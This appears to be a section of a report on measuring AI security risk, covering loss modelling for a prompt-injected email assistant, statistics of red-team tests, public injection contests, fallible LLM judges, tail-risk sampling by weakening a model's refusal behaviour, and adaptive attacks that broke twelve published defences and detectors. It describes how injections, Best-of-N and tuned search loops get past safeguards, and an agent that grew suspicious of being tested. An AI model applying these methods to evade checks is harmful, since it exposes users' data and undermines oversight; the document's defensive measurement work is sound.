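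Hubbard and Seiersen, in their chapter *Calibrated Estimates*, claim that most people are bad at assigning probabilities but can learn to be very good at it. Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, recommends their book but complains that parts of it amount to telling critics they don't understand statistics. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tried two kinds of training and found no improvement from either, which is some evidence against the claim that people can learn this skill. A company should therefore test its own estimators before trusting them, for instance by asking each for twenty 90% ranges on questions with known answers. About 18 of the ranges should contain the answer, and someone who gets only 11 needs to give much wider ranges.

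### A method built for criminals who use AI

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine calibrated judgement with simulation. They wanted to know how much more damage attackers will do as AI models get better at helping them, so the method isn't about attacks on an AI system. It has six steps:

1. The analysts choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories they suggest allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few representative ones.
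2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of an attempt and the damage if it succeeds.
3. They estimate all of these for attackers who don't use AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. They pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble a step of the attack, such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.
5. They ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them.
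6. A program turns the ranges into probability distributions, draws one value from each and calculates the year's damage. It does this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation.

The program multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. Where the attacker has several independent routes with probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)\cdots(1 - P_K)$$

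The attack–defence trees replaced these probability rules with taking the highest or lowest score. In each draw, the program uses only one expert's ranges, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest. The output is a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $5 million in damage this year".

Murray and colleagues also checked whether their expert review worked. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but any security team could copy the test with little effort.

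A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI models of the time raised the estimated damage in seven. The study's nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

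The owners of the email assistant need the scenario, the ranges and the simulation, but not the hacking benchmark, because they can measure how often attacks work on their own system. Their baseline would be the losses malicious mail causes when people read it without an assistant.

They would also inherit two weaknesses that Murray and colleagues admit. Experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the simulation probably underestimates rare, very large losses. It also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, though more people would presumably try an attack that works.

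### Language models as the panel of experts

Building one of these risk models with an expert panel can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and security. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the panel. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning, and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had another instance of the model write the summaries.

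Nobody can observe the true probability that a given criminal group would succeed, so the researchers tested the panel on known numbers. They took published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one agent's rate, and had the panel estimate it from the others in a single round. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the mean of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. This correlation disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels' estimates relied on prior knowledge of them.

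The models were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a simulation that used them would give too narrow a result. The five roles didn't add much variety. In a replication of the companion study's ransomware panel, answers from different roles on the same model were only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while answers from the same role on different models were 4.4 points apart. A team that tries this should use several models and look at the first-round answers.

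Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with people. In an earlier study of malware development, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel, and Opus 4.1 came within 12.8. The models tracked human experts less well on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers.

Panelists' written reasons can reveal mistakes in their estimates. According to the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the amount paid, four of the five panelists on each model multiplied these figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found this by reading the panelists' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

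This is good evidence that a language model can estimate a missing success rate between known ones. Estimating the cost of a leaked salary file is a different task, because the model has no list of similar answers to work from.

### The email assistant's annual loss

Suppose a provider runs the email assistant for many companies. It reads 10 million emails a day, 0.1% of them contain an attack on the assistant, and 0.2% of those attacks succeed:

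$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.002 = 20 \text{ compromises a day}$$

The Open Group advises analysing one kind of loss at a time, so this example counts only compromises in which the AI system's reply discloses private data. At 7,300 compromises a year and an average loss of $1,000 each, the expected annual loss is $7.3 million.

All four inputs are invented, and a real provider would know some of them much better than others. It can count its emails, and testing narrows its estimate of the success rate. The malicious share is harder to estimate because failed attacks often go unnoticed. Cost data is also scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses cyber insurance claims to judge the size of losses but does not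 treat them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims.

The table replaces each figure with a 90% range. The fourth column shows the annual loss at each end of that range when the other inputs stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Annual loss | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per day | 10 million | 8 to 12.5 million | $5.8 to 9.1 million | Under 1% |
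| Malicious share | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.5% | $1.5 to 36.5 million | 31% |
| Attack success rate | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | $3.7 to 14.6 million | 6% |
| Average loss per compromise | $1,000 | $100 to $10,000 | $0.7 to 73 million | 63% |

The simulation draws a value for each input, multiplies them by each other and by 365, and repeats. The draws come from log-normal distributions, which The Open Group recommends where a loss could have a "fat tail" of very large values. With four independent log-normal inputs, a formula gives the same answer as a long simulation. The spread of each input, σᵢ, and of the annual loss, σ, are

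$$\sigma_i = \frac{\ln(\text{high}_i / \text{low}_i)}{3.29} \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \sigma_4^2} \approx 1.76$$

The last column of the table shows each input's share of σ². The median annual loss is still $7.3 million, but the 90% range runs from $0.4 million to $133 million. The mean is the median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or about $35 million. So multiplying the central values understates the expected loss by a factor of nearly five, because it leaves out the draws in which several inputs are high at once. About four in five draws fall below the mean. An executive may find the 14% chance of losing over $50 million more useful than the mean.

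Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the average loss per compromise. Knowing the success rate exactly would barely narrow the range, to between $0.4 million and $122 million, while knowing that a compromise costs $1,000 on average would narrow it to between $1.2 million and $43 million. A team would therefore learn more from working out what past leaks cost than from running more attack tests. This assumes that 0.1% to 0.4% is a fair range for the success rate, but a new kind of attack could push the rate well outside it.

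The best input to reduce may not be the most uncertain one, because halving any of the four inputs halves the expected loss. A detector that halves the success rate cuts the expected loss by about $17 million a year, even though that rate adds little to the uncertainty.

The $35 million expected loss also assumes that the malicious share and the success rate are independent. If they tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the expected loss is $43 million.

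### Microsoft's objection to multiplying

Microsoft rejects ranking risks in very large systems by multiplying impact by likelihood. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world. Microsoft argues that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood gives "false comfort" and creates pressure to dismiss severe risks as unlikely.

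Under this approach, impact should set the priority and likelihood should shape the response. A leak of salary data would get attention however rare it is. If leaks happen once a year, a person can investigate each one, but at twenty a day the provider needs automated controls.

Risk analysts can reply that the error comes from using a rate per interaction. Each email has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a compromise and an expected cost of a fifth of a cent. Someone who rates likelihood per email will give the risk the lowest possible score. But the assistant reads 3.65 billion emails a year, so the expected annual loss is $7.3 million even with the central values. FAIR avoids this error by counting events per period, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* avoids it by including usage in its formula, along with severity and probability.

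*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single agent while it works. In the paper's example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. The system counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the tokens it uses. When a count exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless runs of similar tasks, the system prompts the agent to reconsider.

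On the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Fixed rules in the same system, such as a list of permitted recipients, account for some of that reduction. The counts also measure activity rather than harm, so one email with a salary spreadsheet attached would hardly raise them.

Microsoft's alternative doesn't help an owner choose between two severe risks when they can afford to reduce only one, or decide how much to spend on either.

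But even when losses are totalled, multiplying probability by loss is unreliable if the probability is a guess and the loss would be ruinous. Suppose a flaw could let an attacker empty every mailbox at once, at a cost of $5 billion. If an expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss is $5 million, well below the $35 million from ordinary leaks. At 1 in 100, it is $50 million, and the flaw moves to the top of the list. No test of the assistant could distinguish between those two probabilities, and the company might not survive the attack at either one. Microsoft's rule works better here because it ranks the flaw near the top without needing a probability. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend modelling such tail risks separately.

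The objection also applies when the harm falls on someone else. The Open Group values a loss from the asset owner's point of view, and counts harm to other people only through what their reactions cost the owner. It doesn't count a loss until somebody observes it. If the assistant leaks a customer's private letter and nobody finds out, the provider's annual loss is unchanged. Better monitoring would raise the provider's estimated loss, because the provider would discover more leaks.

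## Whether testing can show that a failure is rare

Testing can show that a failure is rare, but only for the system as tested and for attacks like the ones in the test. People who manage attack success as a rate rely on such tests, while Willison points to their limits when he warns against trusting a long run of failed attacks. The expected-loss estimate used a 0.2% success rate for attacks on the email assistant, and a team needs a large test to support a rate that low.

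### What a clean test proves

Suppose every attack on the assistant succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The number of successes *s* in *n* attempts then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s}$$

If the true success rate of an attack is 1%, the chance that a hundred attacks all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A team that sees no successes in a hundred attacks therefore can't rule out a success rate of 1%.

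A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method takes the measured rate *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is the typical size of the chance error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When no attack succeeds, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the team knew the rate exactly. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

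They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near zero (*z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence):

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and tends to be slightly too wide. The table shows the results of all three methods for the invented test of the email assistant, which had nine leaks in 150 attempts, and for a test of the same size with no leaks.

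| Method | 9 leaks in 150 attempts | 0 leaks in 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% to 9.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 3.2% to 11.0% | 0% to 2.5% |
| Exact | 2.8% to 11.1% | 0% to 2.4% |

For a clean test, in which no attack succeeds, an engineer can work out the upper limit by hand. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

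$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a team runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing one below one in a million takes about three million. To allow one failure and still show a rate below 1%, the team needs 473 trials, and to allow two it needs 628.

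The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, since the team only wants to know how high the rate could be. The intervals in the table split it between both ends, so their upper limits for a clean test are closer to 3.7/*n*. The statistics library SciPy computes either kind:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(9, 150).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")              # 3.2% to 11.0%
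binomtest(0, 299, alternative="less").proportion_ci(0.95)    # 0% to 1.0%
```

A good system can easily fail this test. If the assistant's true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it gets through 299 attacks without a leak only 22% of the time. The team will then be tempted to adjust something and try again, which weakens the evidence. A version with a true rate of 1% passes by luck about one time in twenty, so if the team tries ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team should set the number of attempts beforehand and report every run, including the failed ones.

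### Six thousand failed attacks on an email assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack Fiu, an assistant that read incoming email and had access to a file of secrets. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 and the agent software OpenClaw, with about 15 lines of instructions telling it to keep the secrets and ignore commands in emails. The contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026), eventually offered $1,000 to the first person to extract the file. In June, Willison (2026) reported final figures of 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, none of them successful.

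If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But one person's emails tend to resemble each other, and one participant sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each person once gives a limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Both limits are impressive for a system with so few defences. However, the provider in the expected-loss example faces 10,000 attacks a day, so even a rate of 0.05% would allow five compromises a day.

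Even attempts by different people weren't independent, because they all reached the same agent and it kept notes. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000 emails. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping messages that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A subtle attack that arrived among hundreds of crude ones therefore reached an agent that was already suspicious, whereas in normal use it would arrive among routine emails.

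The bound of 0.05% depends heavily on an assumption that the contest didn't meet. If everything between two restarts counted as a single trial, there would be a handful of trials, and five clean trials give an upper limit of 45%. That way of counting is too strict, since thousands of different messages did fail.

The rules allowed attacks only by email and banned automated mass sending. Fiu checked its mail every three hours, and people whose attacks failed got no reply to learn from. Both bounds therefore apply to people who would write a few messages, mostly without feedback, for a chance at $1,000. Irarrázaval expects a patient attacker who builds rapport over 20 emails to be more dangerous. Willison thought the result showed real progress in model training, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

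An earlier contest shows how much the attackers' information and the choice of model can matter. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant 461,640 times. They knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt. Of 208,095 distinct messages, about 3,000 got past the defences and made the assistant send an unauthorised email. The contest used two weaker models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Fiu's clean record came from the model and how much from the feedback. The researchers also tested newer models with 500 attacks that a language model wrote using techniques that had worked before. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

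### Attempts that share a scenario

Most tests of AI agents make several attempts in each scenario, and those attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If the assistant has a weakness in one scenario, such as a shared folder that mixes public and private files, many of the attacks there will succeed. Statisticians call the attempts in one scenario a cluster, and treating them as independent makes a result look more precise than it is.

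Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the errors within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, *s̄* is the overall success rate, and *c* runs over the clusters. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In another it was only 10% larger, so a team has to calculate the clustered standard error for its own test.

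In the invented test of the email assistant, 12 of 600 attempts succeeded, in five of the 40 scenarios. Suppose those five scenarios had 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes. The ordinary standard error is 0.57 percentage points. To calculate the clustered standard error, we square the difference between each scenario's successes and its expected count. With 15 attempts per scenario and a 2% success rate, the expected count is 0.3, so the scenario with four successes contributes (4 − 0.3)² = 13.69, and each of the 35 scenarios with none contributes 0.09. The total across all 40 is 30.4, which gives a standard error of √30.4 / 600, or 0.92 percentage points. The 600 attempts therefore give about as much information as 600 × (0.57/0.92)², or roughly 230, independent attempts. Using 230 instead of 600 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 1.1–3.5% to 0.8–4.7%.

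Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. All 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. A Wilson interval for the success rate that ignores this clustering runs from 0.3% to 0.9%. The same data can be used to estimate the share of such scenarios that have a weakness 200 attempts would find. That estimate is one in 14, with an interval from 1.3% to 31%.

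Clean results need the same treatment:

| Clean test | Upper limit if attempts are independent | Upper limit if each group counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge: 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode: 1,290 attempts in 129 scenarios | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Claude models with auto mode: 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | 0.42% | 4.1% |

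The last row comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, using scenarios that the evaluator withheld from Anthropic. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models, but it is unclear from the statement whether each model faced all 720. If the attempts were divided among the models, the limits for any one model are higher.

Within three weeks of that announcement, Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 with auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. This doesn't contradict the clean test, because the attack arguably wasn't prompt injection. As a reader pointed out to Willison, the model never followed an attacker's hidden instruction. That distinction would matter less to a company that had lost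 secrets through the attack.

When a team can run more tests, it should usually add scenarios rather than attempts per scenario. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, but even unlimited repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Each doubling of the number of questions halves the variance. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that calculates intervals and runs significance tests from a table of individual results, so teams don't have to program the formulas themselves.

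### When the judge is wrong

Suppose 12 of the 600 attempts succeed, and an LLM judges them all. It catches 90% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of failed ones (its specificity). On average, it flags about 11 of the 12 successful attacks and about 18 of the 588 failed ones. The team reports a success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2.0%, and most of the flagged attacks actually failed. When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge gives misleading results, because it has many more chances to misjudge a failed attack than a successful one.

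Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0474 + 0.97 - 1}{0.90 + 0.97 - 1} = 2.0\%$$

The team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. If the team used 50 successful and 200 failed attacks, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for 28 flags runs from 0% to about 5.2%, so the corrected test can't show that the assistant leaks at all.

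It is better to spend an afternoon reading all 28 flagged drafts, which removes the false alarms without any formula. The only remaining errors are then the leaks that the judge missed, which are harder to find. Under the measurement specification, two people read 100 drafts in which the code found no leak. If they also find none, up to 3% of such drafts could still contain one, by the rule of three. That is more than the 2% rate the team set out to measure, so the two readers should read several hundred drafts. Missed leaks also weaken a clean result, so a team whose judge catches 80% of leaks needs 373 clean trials instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

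The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as on the labelled examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt this for attack tests. It compares four judge models' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreaks. The judges had agreed well with people in earlier studies, but here their accuracy depended on the attack, the target model and the topic, and on average it was only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful.

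Some attacks benefit from a judge's errors even though nobody designed them to. The Best-of-N method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to select responses the judge has rated wrongly. A team that reports the share of scenarios with at least one success has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 15 attempts per scenario, a judge with 97% specificity and independent errors will wrongly flag at least one response in 37% of scenarios, even if every attack fails. Code that searches for a planted salary figure is far less prone to these errors than a model that decides whether a reply is harmful.

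### Failures too rare to sample directly

A provider with millions of users may care about a failure that happens once in a million replies. Three million clean trials would be slow and expensive, and a judge would have to read all of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The method samples from a version of the model built to misbehave often, then corrects for how much more likely that version was than the original to produce each bad output.

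For example, suppose there is only one harmful reply to a query. The unsafe version writes it 20% of the time and the original model 0.002% of the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version the reply appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.002%/20%, or 0.0001, of a harmful reply, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 500 = 0.002%. Someone sampling from the original model would wait 50,000 replies on average to see it once. In general, for outputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ from the unsafe version,

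$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give to an output, and *h* is 1 if a judge calls the output harmful and 0 otherwise.

To make the unsafe version, the researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request, and partly remove it. If they remove too much, the altered model writes harmful replies that the original almost never would, and the estimate depends on a few samples with very large weights. They therefore blend the altered model with the original, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the best combination.

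They tested the method on five fairly small open models, using 313 plainly harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. With about 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The estimates from ordinary sampling were themselves uncertain. For example, ten harmful replies in 10,000 samples give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

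When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 ordinary samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74% may be too high, because the judge had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, and it belongs to the same family of judges that flagged the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

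Their most important result for security is that many rewordings of a request shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For Phi-4, the estimated probability for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. The riskiest rewrite, which merely asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", had a probability of 19%, about 200,000 times as high. The exact factor is doubtful because 10,000 samples are too few to check the one-in-a-million estimate, but direct sampling did confirm that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly.

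An email that almost never fools the assistant is therefore weak evidence about a politer or more formal version of the same email.

Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the provider for the estimates. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before replying. An email assistant that searches files over several steps would need an extension that the researchers sketched but didn't test.

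### Forecasting from the worst queries

A provider also needs to know about queries it hasn't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of perhaps 1,000 queries to estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. They start with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.1% can look safe when someone tries it once.

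The method uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. It converts each query's failure probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line. The method then extends the line to forecast the risk over larger numbers of queries.

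Suppose the worst of 100 malicious emails succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. −ln *p* then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, about two thirds of its earlier value, and a straight line means that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of emails. The provider should therefore expect the worst of 10,000 emails to succeed 4.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 to succeed 13% of the time, even though no tested email succeeded more than 1% of the time.

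Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

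| What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst request, all sample sizes | Within a factor of ten in 72% of cases; average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50 |
| Worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900 | Within a factor of ten in 86% of cases |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from a sample of 1,000 | Average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20 |
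| Whether any request would work more than half the time, judged by sampling real answers | Correct in 75% of cases |

A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude for the worst request. Its estimates were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For a safety estimate, the rate of underestimation matters more than the average error.

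An error of a factor of 50 would make a budget useless, since it could turn the email provider's $7.3 million into $365 million. It's more tolerable when the alternative is to estimate a failure rate of zero because the test found no failures. A forecast that the worst email will work between 1% and 50% of the time is enough to decide that code should limit what the model can do afterwards.

The forecast assumes that queries after launch come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that they didn't study attackers who adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The email provider, which faces 10,000 attacks a day, would reach that limit 100 days after a test with 1,000 emails. Because the line is fitted to ten points, missing one bad query in the test can also change the forecast considerably.

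Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each query, then predicted the highest risk among queries they had set aside. The predictions were accurate, but the data were 7,725 rewrites of only 309 requests, split at random. Most of the queries set aside must therefore have had rewrites of the same request in the data used to make the predictions. The same clustering problem makes this test easier than real use would be.

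### Evidence that would settle how far to trust the estimates

The easiest useful experiment would repeat that last test with whole requests held out, so that no rewrite of a held-out request is used to make the forecast. For the email assistant, the researchers would hold out entire attack goals and groups of attackers. If the predictions stay accurate, the method has learned something about new attacks, but if they become much less accurate, it has mostly learned to recognise paraphrases.

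Someone should also check the very small estimates directly. A laboratory could pick 20 queries with estimated risks near one in a million, draw 30 million ordinary samples for each from a small open model, and have people read every flagged answer. If the estimates are right, they should find about 30 real failures per query. This would be fairly expensive but needs no new ideas, and it would test the method in the range where providers want to use it.

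The most persuasive evidence would come from deployed systems. A provider could publish a 95% upper limit on the number of leaks over the next three months, then count the leaks that occur. Undetected leaks would make any forecast look good, so the provider would have to search for them, for instance by checking outgoing mail for planted figures and having people read a random sample of replies. A single limit that held would be weak evidence. If twenty providers did this, about nineteen limits should hold, and if only twelve did, the published limits would need to be much higher. Investigating each miss could show whether the calculation was wrong or the attackers had changed.

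## Whether a measured rate holds against an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response, so the success rate of attacks depends on what attackers have learned so far. An accident rate stays fairly steady because nobody is trying to raise it. If a machine jams once in 500 uses, its owner can expect about two jams in the next thousand. But if one email in 500 fools the email assistant, an attacker who finds that email will send it again.

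The provider in the expected-loss example has 7,300 compromises a year from 10,000 attacks a day. Suppose somebody finds a message that works 80% of the time, and attackers use it in 500 of their daily emails. It causes 400 compromises a day until the provider blocks it. If this happens four times a year and each block takes three days, the year's total rises by 4,800. If each block takes a month, it rises by 48,000. Halving the ordinary success rate would prevent only 3,650. These numbers are invented, but any calculation with one fixed success rate leaves out how fast the provider responds.

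Willison and David C want designs that limit the damage whatever the measured rate. Developers who publish rates can answer that they now test with attackers who adapt. The dispute is therefore about how well hired or automated attackers represent real ones.

### Twelve defences against tuned attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing and tuning the attack for each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

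The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used a loop instead. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how close each comes to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable on language models.
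- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that work.
- Search keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model alter the most promising ones.
- Human red-teaming was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Approach | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Developers add instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
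| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Detectors | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret checks | A hidden test reveals whether a text has hijacked the model | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 76% to 95% |

Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. MELON's lower figure is for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence, and the higher is for one who had its paper and code. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack success rate against MELON by about 19 points, but attacks still succeeded three times out of four.

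On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. However, there were hundreds of contestants, and a success by any one of them counted for the group.

These percentages aren't comparable to a rate per attempt, such as the 3.70% for Opus 5 in the browser. A rate of 95% means the search eventually found a working prompt in 95% of cases. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately left aside how much work that took. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when the defence was a detector, its confidence score after each try. An attacker who emails the assistant sees no confidence score and may get no reply at all.

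The result is still very damaging for the defences, because their developers had presented near-zero rates as evidence of robustness. It also fits David C's argument, because all 12 defences depend on how a model reacts to text, and none is a permission check or a network block. Nasr and colleagues see some value in detectors, which stop unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a good evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only after the evaluators have tried hard to break it.

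### Old templates and fresh wording

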